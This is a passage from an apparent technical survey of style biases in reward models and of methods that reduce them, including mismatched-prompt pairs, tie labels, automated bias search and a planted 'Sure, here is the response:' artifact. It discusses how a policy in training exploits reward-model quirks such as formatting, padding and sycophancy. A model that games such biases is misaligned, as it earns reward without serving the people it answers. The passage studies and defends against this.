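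These comparisons aren't matched. A stronger language model may both format more and answer better, so some of the apparent preference for bold type may be a preference for better answers. The Arena votes are still a useful warning against replacing human raters with a language model. So are the results of Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, in which three commercial language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people were about evenly split.

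Zhang and colleagues make a fair argument against simply copying human taste. Adding bold type is much easier than improving content, so a policy in training will exploit even a real human preference. Someone who likes a list in one answer may not want one in every answer. A single measure of human skew can't capture this because it averages over questions where a list helps and questions where it hurts.

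A reward model's style preferences can also vary by question. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) tested a leading open reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, with matched answers. On a broad mixture of prompts, it favoured bold type but not lists. On requests for how-to guides, it strongly favoured lists, as many people would. It makes sense to measure both the model's and the raters' preferences on the kind of prompt the model will be used for, and to set the target for that kind of prompt.

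### Starting from a list of features

The simplest way to choose features is to list the likely ones, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with five and Zhang and colleagues with seven. A list is easy to test, and people can judge every feature on it, but it contains only features somebody thought of. Neither of these lists includes hedging, for example. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, put a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, and the accuracy of five reward models fell by 22.6% on average.

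A developer working from a list may also get the direction of a bias wrong, because it differs between models. Fein and colleagues gave reward models three answers to school mathematics problems: a correct one of about 170 words, a wrong one of similar length, and a correct one padded to about 480 words. An older model preferred the correct answer to the wrong one more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models did the reverse, and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and appear to have overcorrected. Adding pairs that penalise length would make these models worse.

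### Searching for what a particular model rewards

Wang and colleagues use a language model to read sampled answers with their scores and propose features that might explain the high ones. Other language models then write each answer with and without the feature, and the average difference in reward measures its effect. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model scores answers with it higher on average, while a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses those answers less than half the time. The search keeps the most promising candidates, generates variations on them and tests again.

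One run, on questions about political opinions, first tested whether spelling errors raised the score. They lowered it by 0.40 on average, and repeated words lowered it by 0.76. Extra spacing between words raised it by 0.91. The search ended with triple spaces, a feature people would be unlikely to list in advance. Triple spaces raised the score by 0.41, although the judge preferred them only 3% of the time.

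Wang and colleagues' final 17 candidates had all passed a strict statistical check, but only 10 held up on new prompts. Candidates from a search therefore need to be tested on new prompts before anyone builds training data around them. The search also assumes that the judge's preferences match people's, which is least safe for features such as sycophancy. *BiasScope* (2026) applies a similar loop to language models that act as judges. It alters answers using known biases, collects the judge's explanations of its own mistakes, and has a second model look for new biases in those explanations.

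### RewardExplainer, from search to retraining

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) find biases and then use retraining to reduce them. They train a small language model, the explainer, to read a prompt with two scored answers and describe what the higher-scoring answer does more of.

The explainer first learns to imitate descriptions that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs. It then proposes descriptions for another 4,000 pairs. To test each description, a rewriter adds the described feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The description passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score. Further training makes the explainer more likely to propose descriptions that pass.

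In one example, the reward model responded to the appearance of a worked solution. The prompt asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. The higher-scoring answer works through several steps to reach v = 24, and the lower-scoring answer only states v = 4, so both are wrong. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the short answer raised its score by 1.31, and removing the steps from the long one lowered its score by 3.59.

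On new pairs scored by a reward model called FsfairX, 48.4% of the descriptions from the smallest explainer passed in both directions, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's. The test is lenient, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If rewriting moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of descriptions would pass.

To find biases, He and colleagues run the explainer on 50 pairs for each reward model. They keep a description only if it passes the two-way test and comes from a pair where the reward model disagreed with the human label. GPT-5.5 then merges and filters what is left. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six features:

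- padding that repeats the same content
- polished, expert-sounding wording
- restating details from the user's prompt
- adding related topics that the user didn't ask about
- more assertive wording, such as "should" for "can"
- precise-sounding statements of uncertainty

The search was less open-ended than it looks because GPT-4o's instructions suggested possible shortcuts, such as length, redundancy, "prestige language" and confidence. At least three of the six features closely match those suggestions. About a fifth of the explainer's training pairs also came from collections built around known biases, including Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs.

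The human label is limited evidence about a feature, because it applies to the original pair and not to the feature itself. Suppose a reward model favours answers that restate the user's details, and this makes it choose the wrong answer in three pairs but helps it choose the right one in thirty. The feature would still pass the filter. Finding out whether people dislike the feature would require showing them matched answers.

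For each feature, He and colleagues took 500 pairs from a public preference data set, left the chosen answer unchanged and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected one. A separate GPT-4o call checked that only the rejected answer had the feature and that the chosen answer was still better in substance. For RM-Mistral-7B, 775 of 3,000 pairs passed this check and met a length limit. The edited answer is still labelled as rejected, so training on these pairs teaches the reward model to penalise the feature.

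They retrained three reward models on an equal mix of the targeted pairs and ordinary ones. As a control, they retrained the same models on the same total number of ordinary pairs. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test whether superficial features mislead a reward model, and JudgeBench tests general ability. Each cell below gives accuracy before retraining, after retraining on ordinary pairs alone, and after retraining on the mix.

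| Reward model | RewardHackBench | Its style category | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 74.6 / 79.8 / 78.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 72.0 / 75.7 / 75.1 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork 1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 80.3 / 79.8 / 79.8 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

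The targeted pairs helped, but on RewardHackBench the control, which used ordinary data, achieved 60 to 71% of the same improvement. In the style category, where targeted pairs would be expected to matter most, the control did as well or slightly better. The percentages are consistent with a category of 193 items, which would make these differences two items at most. The targeted pairs had the clearest advantage on sycophancy, where ordinary data made all three models worse. The mixture scored about 6 points above the control for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B, and 1 point above it for Skywork. FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B also did better with the targeted pairs on JudgeBiasBench, by 5.3 and 4.4 points.

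This is decent evidence that targeted pairs help more than additional data alone, at least for models with a lot of room to improve. Showing that the search was worthwhile would require a second control, with the same number of pairs built from a list such as Bharadwaj and colleagues' five features.

### Leaving the features unnamed

RRM, which uses mismatched prompts, and Crome, which edits content, need no list of style features. In principle, both could weaken biases that nobody has noticed, including those involving triple spaces. But the developer can't set a different target for each feature. For example, a tie under the wrong prompt weakens the reward model's preference for structure as much as its preference for jargon, even though people like only the structure.

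Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) provide a rough comparison in *BiasReducer*. They retrained five reward models with a version of RRM's method and, separately, with pairs built around named features such as length, confidence and sycophancy. On the hard part of RM-Bench, the models gained an average of 4.2 points with the RRM version and 2.0 with the named-feature pairs. The gains were 4.8 and 4.2, respectively, on a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons where style conflicts with the human verdict, and 4.6 and 3.5 on JudgeBiasBench.

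The RRM version did better on all three tests for four of the models. Named features did better on all three for RM-Mistral-7B, with the largest gap on the Arena set (15.0 points to 7.2). That model had started with the lowest accuracy on both the Arena set and RM-Bench. Named features may work better when a reward model relies heavily on one of them, but one model is weak evidence for this. Both methods were baselines for a different technique, so they may not have been tuned much.

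The technique edits the last layer of a trained reward model, with a separate correction for each feature. It doesn't train on pairs, but it does test whether the choice of feature matters. BiasReducer compared the single correction that had worked best on the original data with a correction chosen separately for each test set. Choosing separately raised the average gain from 10.1 to 15.7 points on the Arena comparisons and from 1.0 to 6.0 on JudgeBiasBench, but made results very slightly worse on RM-Bench. The best feature to correct therefore often depends on the data, which is a reason to measure bias before building pairs.

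### Which features are worth varying

The easiest check is to look for imbalance in the training data by taking the pairs where only one answer has the feature and counting how often that answer won. Even a few unbalanced pairs can bias the model. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on about 71,600 pairs after removing those that contained lists, and it chose the list in 51% of matched pairs. Adding 0.7% more pairs, all won by the list, raised this to 77.5%. However, balanced data doesn't guarantee an unbiased model. A model trained on data without any bold type still preferred bold in 57.5% of pairs, perhaps because of what the underlying language model had already learned.

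Measuring a feature's effect on the score requires only answers and their rewards, not human labels. BiasReducer ranked features by how closely the reward varied with each one and by how much correcting it changed the scores. On JudgeBiasBench, the features selected by this ranking included the best one to correct in 86% of cases. With only 100 examples from each part of a test set, the ranking led to the same choice as the full data 89% of the time. But a large effect may be justified, as with correctness, which reward models should respond to strongly.

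Only people can show whether the effect is unwanted. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid one dollar per judgement, so 100 pairs with three judgements each cost about 300 dollars per feature, before fees. That's little compared with the cost of training against the wrong target. For features on which raters barely agree, such as length, more judgements per pair would be worth paying for.

Finally, a rewriter has to be able to change the feature without changing the content. This is easy with bold type, and possible with length if the extra words are padding. But in an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the lengthened answer about exercise also adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a claim about cortisol. Two of RewardExplainer's features have the same problem, because adding a related topic or a confidence range adds a claim, which may be useful or false.

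Only some kinds of sycophancy can be varied without changing an answer's substance. A rewriter can add "What an insightful question!" and leave the rest alone. But if the user says that modern art is lazy, changing whether the answer agrees also changes its position. Fein and colleagues found the same entanglement inside reward models. They selected questions that each model could answer correctly and then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models favored the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. When they tried to remove the direction in the model's internal activity that tracked agreement, they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less agreement with correct ones.

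Vagueness is mostly unsuitable as a style feature to vary. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the vague version touch on many aspects and the specific version go deeper into one, so the two answers contain different information by design. People are right to prefer the specific one, and a pair like this belongs with the content-degrading pairs.

By these checks, jargon is the best candidate of the five. Answers with more jargon won slightly more often than not in the training data, the reward models overrate jargon by 27 points compared with people, and a rewriter can often replace a technical term with a plain one, although not when the technical term is more precise. Length is worth varying if the model in question overrates it, but only by adding or removing padding. Flattery makes a reasonable style-only pair if the answer's position stays the same. Structure is generally a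 poor target, but may be a good one for prompts where people prefer prose.

### When one fix moves another feature

Features tend to occur together in ordinary answers, and correcting a reward model's bias toward one can increase its bias toward another. Zhang and colleagues found an example in OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX that its developers had retrained to reduce several biases, though not formatting. The preference for bold type fell from 95.5% to 77.5% of matched pairs, while the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. The preference for openings such as "Sure" reversed, falling from 59.5% to 30.5%.

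A simple linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose bold type and lists have a correlation of 0.8, and a reward model fitted to human labels gives each a weight of 0.5, measured in standard deviations. Adding tie labels for bold type forces its weight to zero. The human labels haven't changed, so the best remaining fit raises the weight on lists to 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. An answer with both bold type and lists keeps nearly all of its bonus. If the developer also adds ties for lists, the weight can shift to length or to a feature nobody has measured. Fein and colleagues give a similar explanation for why correcting a single feature tends to redirect a bias instead of removing it.

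This isn't inevitable. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on pooled pairs for length, jargon and vagueness, the model's skew on all three moved closer to people's. They don't report that model's results for structure or sycophancy, so we can't tell whether the bias moved there. A developer can check for this with little extra work by keeping matched pairs for every feature on the list, including those left out of training, and scoring them again after retraining. Checking features that aren't on the list requires repeating a search like Wang and colleagues' on the retrained model.

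## Training on answers paired with the wrong prompt

Mismatched-prompt pairs are the easiest constructed pairs to make because every answer in them already exists. A developer takes answers from one part of the preference data and pairs them with prompts from another. No language model has to rewrite anything, so a rewriter's style can't affect the labels. RRM is the main method of this kind, and two other groups have since retrained it on different data and models.

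### From one preference pair to fifteen

Liu and colleagues start with a list of preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. They shuffle two copies of the list and line them up with the original, which gives each prompt its own two answers and four from other prompts.

Suppose the prompt "Why does ice float on water?" comes with the plain answer as chosen and the wrong one ("water shrinks by about 9%") as rejected. The first shuffle happens to put the passport prompt next to it, with a useful answer and a vague one. The second brings in "How long should I boil an egg?", also with a useful answer and a vague one. Six answers make 15 possible pairs, and three rules label them:

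- If both answers belong to the prompt, the human label stands.
- If only one does, that one wins.
- If neither does, the pair is a tie.

| Pairs under the ice prompt | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ice answer and wrong ice answer | 1 | Plain wins (the original label) |
| Plain ice answer and each borrowed answer | 4 | Plain wins |
| Wrong ice answer and each borrowed answer | 4 | Wrong ice answer wins |
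| Two borrowed answers | 6 | Tie |

The same six answers could also go under the passport and egg prompts, which would make 45 combinations in all. Liu and colleagues use only the 15 under the ice prompt because the other two prompts get their own borrowed answers.

In two of the six ties, both answers come from the same borrowed pair. One compares the useful passport answer with the vague one, and the other does the same for the eggs. These two ties are the closest to a controlled experiment, because an annotator has already compared the same texts and only the prompt has changed. If the useful passport answer won partly because of its bullet points, the tie discourages the model from rewarding them under the ice prompt. The other four ties each compare a passport answer with an egg answer.

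### Why the recipe needs no list of features

In the pairs added by the double shuffle, every answer, correct or not, wins four times and loses four times. For example, the plain ice answer beats four borrowed answers under its own prompt. Each of the two shuffles also pairs it with one other prompt, where it loses to both of that prompt's own answers.

A model that ignores the prompt gives each answer y a fixed score s(y). If all the scores are equal, each win pushes s(y) up by 0.5, each loss pushes it down by 0.5, and a tie has no effect, so four wins and four losses cancel. Because the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in these scores, such a model can do no better on the added pairs than to give every answer the same score. Scoring answers by length, bold type or even a feature nobody has named therefore can't improve on equal scores for these pairs.

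The original pairs still favour some features, but the added pairs dilute this preference. For example, a rare feature might appear only in chosen answers. An answer with this feature is in 15 pairs: its original win, four more wins, four losses and six ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the feature's average label drops from 100% to 53%.

All of this applies only to a model that ignores the prompt. A model that uses the prompt can still reward style only in on-topic answers, as in the counterexample with the product score. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks do this.

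### The filter

Liu and colleagues began with about 700,000 preference pairs from eight public data sets, so the recipe yields 14 times as many new ones, or about 9.8 million. They expected most of these to be too easy to learn much from, so they first trained an ordinary reward model on the original pairs. They then ran it on a random half of the new pairs and kept only those for which the model's probability differed from the label by at least 0.2.

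A pair with a winner passes if the model gave the winner at most an 80% chance, a margin of 1.39 or less. A tie passes if the model gave either answer at least a 70% chance, a margin of 0.85 or more. The final training set, including the originals, had 2.4 million examples, so about 1.7 million of the 4.9 million pairs checked, or roughly 35%, must have passed.

The filter also shifts the data against the first model's biases. A model that overrates length makes more mistakes on pairs where the shorter answer should be preferred, so the filter keeps more of those pairs. The chosen answer was the longer one in about 60% of the original pairs, but in the final training set the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones.

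Unfortunately, the filter raises the share of ties that penalise knowledge that doesn't depend on the prompt, along with those that penalise style. Suppose a tie contains a correct and an incorrect solution to an algebra problem, both under the ice prompt. If the first model can recognise bad algebra, it may favour the correct solution by a wide margin, and the filter then keeps the pair as a tie. If the model has learned nothing about algebra, the filter drops the pair.

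### What happened on RewardBench

Both reward models in the main comparison are pairwise models built on Gemma-2-9b-it, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters. Each went through its training data once.

| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77 | 96.51 |
| Chat Hard | 51.54 | 65.57 |
| Safety | 78.54 | 83.90 |
| Reasoning | 94.58 | 90.62 |
| Average | 80.61 | 84.15 |

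Most of the improvement comes from Chat Hard, where the ordinary model was barely above chance. In about half of the items Lambert and colleagues put in this part of the test, the wrong answer responds to an instruction that resembles the one in the prompt but asks for something else. This is close to RRM's training, which uses answers to other prompts. The 14-point gain is therefore good evidence that RRM makes more use of the prompt, but weaker evidence that it ignores style.

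Some of RRM's gain may also come from having more training data. RRM was trained on 3.4 times as many examples as the ordinary model, and Liu and colleagues had no control trained on a similar number of ordinary pairs. However, they found that one pass through the data worked best, so training the ordinary model for longer would probably not have closed the gap.

The fall in Reasoning is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues comment, about a smaller model, that reasoning may be partly context-free, and this explains the fall better than their suggestion that context-free artifacts affect mathematics and code less. The latter would explain why RRM gained little on Reasoning, but not why it lost four points. A false step in a proof is false under any prompt, and the ties train the model to overlook it when the prompt is about something else. One of the eight data sets has about 162,000 pairs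 on reasoning problems, enough to produce many such ties. Liu and colleagues add that developers can use other rewards for mathematics and code because the answers can be checked.

The lower score may also reflect an improvement. If the ordinary model relied on the boxed final answers in RewardBench's mathematics items, a model that had stopped doing so would score lower without being any worse at mathematics. Running both models on Wu and colleagues' version with the formats swapped would help settle this.

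### The planted phrase

RewardBench mixes relevance, style and correctness, so Liu and colleagues also ran a test with an artifact they added themselves. They put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen answers and none of the rejected ones, then trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM on the altered data.

They sampled 8 or 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it and added the phrase to each answer with a probability of 5, 10, 20 or 50%. They then took the answer each reward model scored highest for each prompt and counted how many of these contained the phrase. If a reward model ignores the phrase, the share should be about the same as among the sampled answers. If it always scores answers with the phrase above those without it, the share is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the probability of adding the phrase and N is the number of answers per prompt. When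 p is 5%, that is 34% for 8 answers and 96% for 64.

The phrase influenced RRM's picks less than the ordinary model's. Liu and colleagues found the same in a second experiment, where they put 10% of the chosen answers in bold type, added an emoji to 10%, and tested the emoji's influence.

These results bear on the weak point in the theory. The test answers all came from a model responding to the prompt. In the added training pairs, an answer with the phrase lost only when it was off topic, and the original pairs, in which both answers were on topic, still favoured the phrase. A network could have fitted both sets of pairs by rewarding the phrase only in on-topic answers. It evidently didn't do so completely, which suggests that what it learned from borrowed answers carried over to on-topic ones.

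It is less clear how far this extends to natural artifacts. The planted phrase is a fixed string unrelated to the rest of the answer, whereas length varies continuously and often comes with useful detail. A network may learn to ignore a fixed opening more easily than it learns to separate padding from explanation.

### Other groups' results

Srivastava and colleagues, a separate team at Google DeepMind, retrained RRM on one public data set, UltraFeedback, with three base models. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, retrained it on a random 70,000 of the 700,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues used. Both groups used RRM as a baseline for their own methods, so they may not have tuned it much. The table gives the change in RewardBench accuracy, in points, from an ordinary reward model to RRM.

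| Experiment | Average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Gemma 9B, pairwise | +3.5 | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 |
| Liu, Gemma 2B, pairwise | +1.2 | +6.5 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| Lu, Gemma 9B, pointwise | +1.3 | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 |
| Lu, Gemma 2B, pointwise | 0.0 | +2.4 | −14.3 | +13.3 |
| Srivastava, Gemma 9B, pairwise | +1.3 | +7.4 | −2.8 | +1.4 |
| Srivastava, Gemma 9B, pointwise | +4.3 | +10.3 | +3.8 | +3.2 |
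| Srivastava, Qwen 7B, pairwise | +3.9 | +12.0 | +1.3 | +2.2 |
| Srivastava, Qwen 7B, pointwise | +5.5 | +13.4 | +4.4 | +3.3 |
| Srivastava, Gemma 2B, pairwise | +12.5 | +10.4 | +5.6 | +32.6 |
| Srivastava, Gemma 2B, pointwise | +1.4 | +11.1 | −0.1 | −5.9 |

Chat Hard improved in all ten experiments. Reasoning improved in seven, so the method doesn't always cause the loss that Liu and colleagues saw. But some of the gains reflect a weak baseline. The ordinary 2B pairwise model in Srivastava and colleagues' work scored 46.7% on Reasoning, below chance, and RRM's 32.6-point gain is measured from that score. Lu and colleagues' ordinary 9B model, trained on a tenth of the data, started at 82.9% instead of 94.6% and had more room to improve.

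Safety is the least predictable, and the two large falls are both from Lu and colleagues. Their handling of ties may be the cause. They regarded ties as undefined for a pointwise model and penalised the squared margin instead. The gradient of the usual tie loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − ½, which never exceeds 0.5, while the gradient of m² is 2m, which keeps growing with the margin. If the model strongly prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one and the two appear as a tie under some other prompt, the squared loss can push against that preference much harder.

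Another cause may be that refusals look off topic. A reply such as "I can't help with that" shares little with the request, while a dangerous answer follows it closely. Lu and colleagues describe this problem in their own method, which trains a decoder to recover the prompt from the answer and favours answers that make this easy. They turn this signal off in the most extreme cases, about 7% of the training data, but the method still scores below the ordinary model on Safety. RRM rewards relevance in a different way and could have the same problem.

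The independent evidence on style is positive but modest. In Srivastava and colleagues' experiments with Gemma 9B, average accuracy on reWordBench rose from 60.0% to 64.7%. In BiasReducer, a version of RRM gained a similar 4.2 points on the hard part of RM-Bench.

### Easy and hard mismatches

An answer about passports is an easy negative for a question about ice, and most reward models can already reject it. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) scored each answer under its own prompt and under four random others. Six released reward models scored between 88% and 99% of answers highest under the right prompt, compared with 20% expected by chance.

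They also fine-tuned small models on 6,667 ordinary preference pairs, without any borrowed answers. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, pairing an answer with a random wrong prompt lowered its score by about two standard deviations. Ordinary training therefore seems to be nearly enough to teach coarse relevance. This supports the decision to filter, since most random mismatches would add little.

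Rejecting an irrelevant answer is much easier than using the prompt to compare two relevant ones. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, argue that standard training widens the score gap between chosen and rejected answers without accounting for the prompt. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that deleting the question generally changed the scores of worked solutions less than deleting some of the steps. This doesn't contradict Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's result, because deleting the question creates no mismatch to detect, and the solution often makes clear what the question was.

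Mao and colleagues address the problem without building new pairs. They split the reward into a part that depends only on the answer and a part that also depends on the prompt, then decide which existing pairs to prioritise in training by how much the two answers differ in the answer-only part. RRM's ties act on much the same difference, since a preference between two answers borrowed from other prompts mostly reflects the answers themselves.

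Reward models have more trouble detecting a wrong prompt when it is close to the right one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had a language model write related prompts that asked for something else. For five of the six reward models, these prompts lowered scores 29% to 48% less than random prompts did. Lu and colleagues tested a subtler mismatch by lengthening answers in two ways, one on topic and one slightly off it. On helpfulness prompts, their ordinary 9B reward model preferred the on-topic version exactly half the time, no better than chance. Their method reached 64.2%.

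Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) presented the earliest of these tests, a benchmark called Contrast Instructions, in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*. They built it from four data sets on question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrase by pairing prompts with similar wording but different meanings. For example, one prompt asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and its partner asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). To find such pairs automatically, they kept pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, so that the prompts were close but not equivalent.

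The benchmark tests whether a reward model scores the right answer to a prompt above the partner prompt's answer, and whether it scores an answer higher under the right prompt than under the partner prompt. Reward models built on LLaMA-7B succeeded on the first test in 53.6% of cases and on the second in 49.4%, where chance is 50%. People scored 82.8% and 81.7%, though these figures come from three of the researchers judging 100 examples.

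The first score is fairer because Bradley–Terry training compares answers only under the same prompt. Adding any constant c(x) to all the scores for prompt x therefore doesn't change the loss. These constants don't cancel when the same answer appears under two prompts, so a model that ranks the answers to each prompt perfectly could still fail the second test. But 53.6% on the first test is still poor. Newer models would probably do better, judging by how they handle related prompts in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments.

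Shen and colleagues chose not to train on swapped answers, to keep their remedy separate from their test. Instead, they replaced words in the training answers with synonyms, and at scoring time they averaged each score with those of similar training examples. Together, these changes raised the scores to 57.3% and 54.1%. RRM doesn't show whether training on swaps between similar prompts would do more, since a random shuffle of 700,000 pairs will seldom put the additive-colour answer under the subtractive-colour question.

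A developer could make the mismatches harder by borrowing answers from similar prompts, but would then have to apply RRM's labels more carefully. The plain ice answer is a good reply to "Why do icebergs float?", so it would be wrong to label it the loser or tie it with an egg answer. Shen and colleagues' upper limit on similarity reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Similar prompts are therefore better suited to pairs with only one borrowed answer, provided the developer checks that the borrowed answer doesn't fit. Ties are safer with distant prompts, where neither answer is useful.

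The rule that on-topic answers win also becomes harder to defend. RRM assumes that a rejected answer is still acceptable for its own prompt, because a language model usually wrote it in response to that prompt. Half of the pairs with one borrowed answer depend on this assumption. In the ice example, the false claim that water shrinks when it freezes wins four times. That is tolerable when the other answer is about eggs, since neither helps the reader. But if the other answer correctly explained why icebergs float, the pair would train the model to prefer a falsehood to a nearly perfect answer.

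Another way to get hard mismatches is to edit the prompt and generate a new answer. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) does this for reward models that judge images. It changes a span of the prompt, such as a colour, a number or a position word, and has the same image generator render both versions from the same random seed. The text equivalent would be to change "Why does ice float on water?" to "Why does ice sink in alcohol?" and have one language model answer both. The two answers would probably be close in length and tone, so the reward model would have to read the prompt to tell which one fits. This method requires generating and checking new answers, whereas RRM borrows existing ones.

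## Training on restyled answers labelled as equal

Ties under the wrong prompt can weaken a reward model's style preferences, but they never include two answers that both fit the prompt. Style-only pairs do, so labelling them as ties also penalises any style bonus the model gives only to relevant answers.

### How a tie moves the scores

For two answers with margin m, the tie loss is

L(m) = −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

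The derivative of log σ(m) is 1 − σ(m), and the derivative of log σ(−m) is −σ(m). The gradient of the loss is therefore

L′(m) = −½ [1 − σ(m) − σ(m)] = σ(m) − ½

It vanishes at m = 0, where σ(m) is ½, and has the same sign as the margin everywhere else.

Suppose the margin is 2. Then σ(2) is 0.88, the loss is 1.13 and the gradient with respect to each score has magnitude 0.38. The training step lowers the higher score and raises the lower one. The gradient's magnitude falls to 0.23 at a margin of 1 and 0.12 at 0.5, so the updates get weaker as the scores converge.

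A tie has the same effect as showing the model the pair twice with opposite labels, each at half weight. At a margin of 2, the label that agrees with the model would push the margin up by 0.12 at full weight, and the label that disagrees would push it down by 0.88. At half weight, they combine to push the margin down by 0.38, which is about three times the push from an ordinary pair at the same margin where annotators agreed with the model.

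This also explains Crome's filter for ties, which works like RRM's. Srivastava and colleagues keep a tie only if an ordinary reward model's preference probability differs from 0.5 by more than 0.2. That difference is |σ(m) − ½|, the size of the gradient, so the filter drops the ties that would have changed the ordinary model least.

The combined loss that they print for Crome appears to have one minus sign too many. It subtracts the tie loss from the preference loss, and minimising it would drive the two scores in every tie apart without limit. The form that is smallest at m = 0 adds the two:

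total loss = Σ −log σ(m) + λ Σ −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The first sum runs over pairs with a winner and the second over ties. The weight λ sets how much the ties count, and Crome uses λ = 1. The extra sign also appears in the 2026 version. It is almost certainly a misprint, because the surrounding text describes the term as encouraging a margin near zero.

### What the 50% stands for

A label of 50% might seem to mean that nobody can tell the answers apart. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give it a weaker meaning. They let the label z be any number from 0 to 1 and train with

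loss = −z log σ(m) − (1 − z) log σ(−m)

which becomes the tie loss at z = ½. Its gradient is σ(m) − z, so the best margin is the one where σ(m) equals z. They interpret z as the share of the whole population that would prefer the first answer. A tie then means that half of all readers would choose each version, even if every one of them had a strong opinion.

Their only assumption is that annotators' labels average out to this share. If 80% of people prefer the first answer, annotators could answer "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40% of the time, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Under this assumption, finer labels give the same average loss as forced choices, with less noise. If annotators had to choose between two equally good answers, their labels would be random, and the model would need many of them to learn that the margin should be zero, whereas a tie gives the average directly.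 In their experiments, replacing some ordinary pairs with the same number of ties improved the reward model.

### Which ties work best

There are several ways to make a tie, and Srivastava and colleagues compared them while keeping Crome's content-changing pairs in every version.

Their default is to place two answers under an unrelated prompt and label them a tie, as in RRM. In one example, two summaries of the themes of *The Chances*, a seventeenth-century comedy, appear under a question about programming for two kinds of serial port.

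A content-aligned tie keeps the original prompt. The rewriter changes the rejected answer's content to match the chosen answer's and tries to leave its style alone. If the rejected answer about ice had bullet points and claimed that water shrinks when it freezes, the rewriter would correct the claim and keep the bullet points. The corrected answer and the chosen one then form a tie. A paraphrase tie just pairs an answer with the rewriter's rewording of it.

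The table shows the gain over RRM, in points, for pairwise models built on Gemma 9B.

| Ties added to Crome | RewardBench average | Chat Hard | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +7.0 | +9.2 |
| Unrelated prompt | +5.4 | +0.7 | +7.2 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +6.8 | +9.9 |
| Content-aligned | +3.4 | −5.3 | +4.5 | +12.5 |
| Unrelated prompt and content-aligned, half each | +4.6 | −1.1 | +5.7 | +11.3 |

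The scores Srivastava and colleagues report don't support their statement that every kind of tie beat training without ties. On RewardBench, paraphrase and content-aligned ties did very slightly worse than no ties. On reWordBench, ties under an unrelated prompt did about a point worse than no ties.

Chat Hard accounts for the whole difference in the RewardBench average. Ties under an unrelated prompt raised the Chat Hard score by 7.7 points compared with no ties, which adds 1.9 points to the average because it weights its four parts equally. As with RRM's gains on Chat Hard, the likely reason is that many of the wrong answers there respond to a different instruction. The other two kinds of ties always keep answers with their own prompt, so they don't train the model to detect a mismatch.

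reWordBench changes the wording or presentation of answers but keeps them on topic. Content-aligned ties train the model on similar comparisons, between two on-topic answers that differ mainly in presentation. The result also fits the theoretical objection to ties with mismatched prompts, that a model can satisfy them and still reward style in relevant answers. But it isn't a clean test of that objection, because reWordBench also includes changes that have little to do with style, such as jailbreak instructions.

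Paraphrase ties also keep the answers on topic, but they gained only 0.7 points on reWordBench over training without ties, while content-aligned ties gained 3.3. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the style changes in a paraphrase don't reflect the variety in real answers. A content-aligned tie starts from two separately written answers, so it can preserve differences in structure and emphasis that a paraphrase wouldn't introduce.

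In Reasoning, training with content-aligned ties scored 2.5 points below training without ties, probably because the rewriter doesn't always fix a wrong solution. If an error survives, the tie trains the model to score a wrong solution as highly as a right one. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the match in content is imperfect and that some of the style changes along with the content.

The main version of Crome uses ties under an unrelated prompt. The mixture looks like the safer default for a developer who cares about both tests, since it came within 0.8 points of the best result on RewardBench and within 1.2 points on reWordBench.

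The Ties part of RewardBench 2 is a more direct check because each question has several right answers. The main version of Crome scored 81.9 on it, compared with 79.9 for RRM and 77.9 for an ordinary model. The improvement is encouraging but small, and this part has only about a hundred questions.

### Penalising different scores for paraphrases

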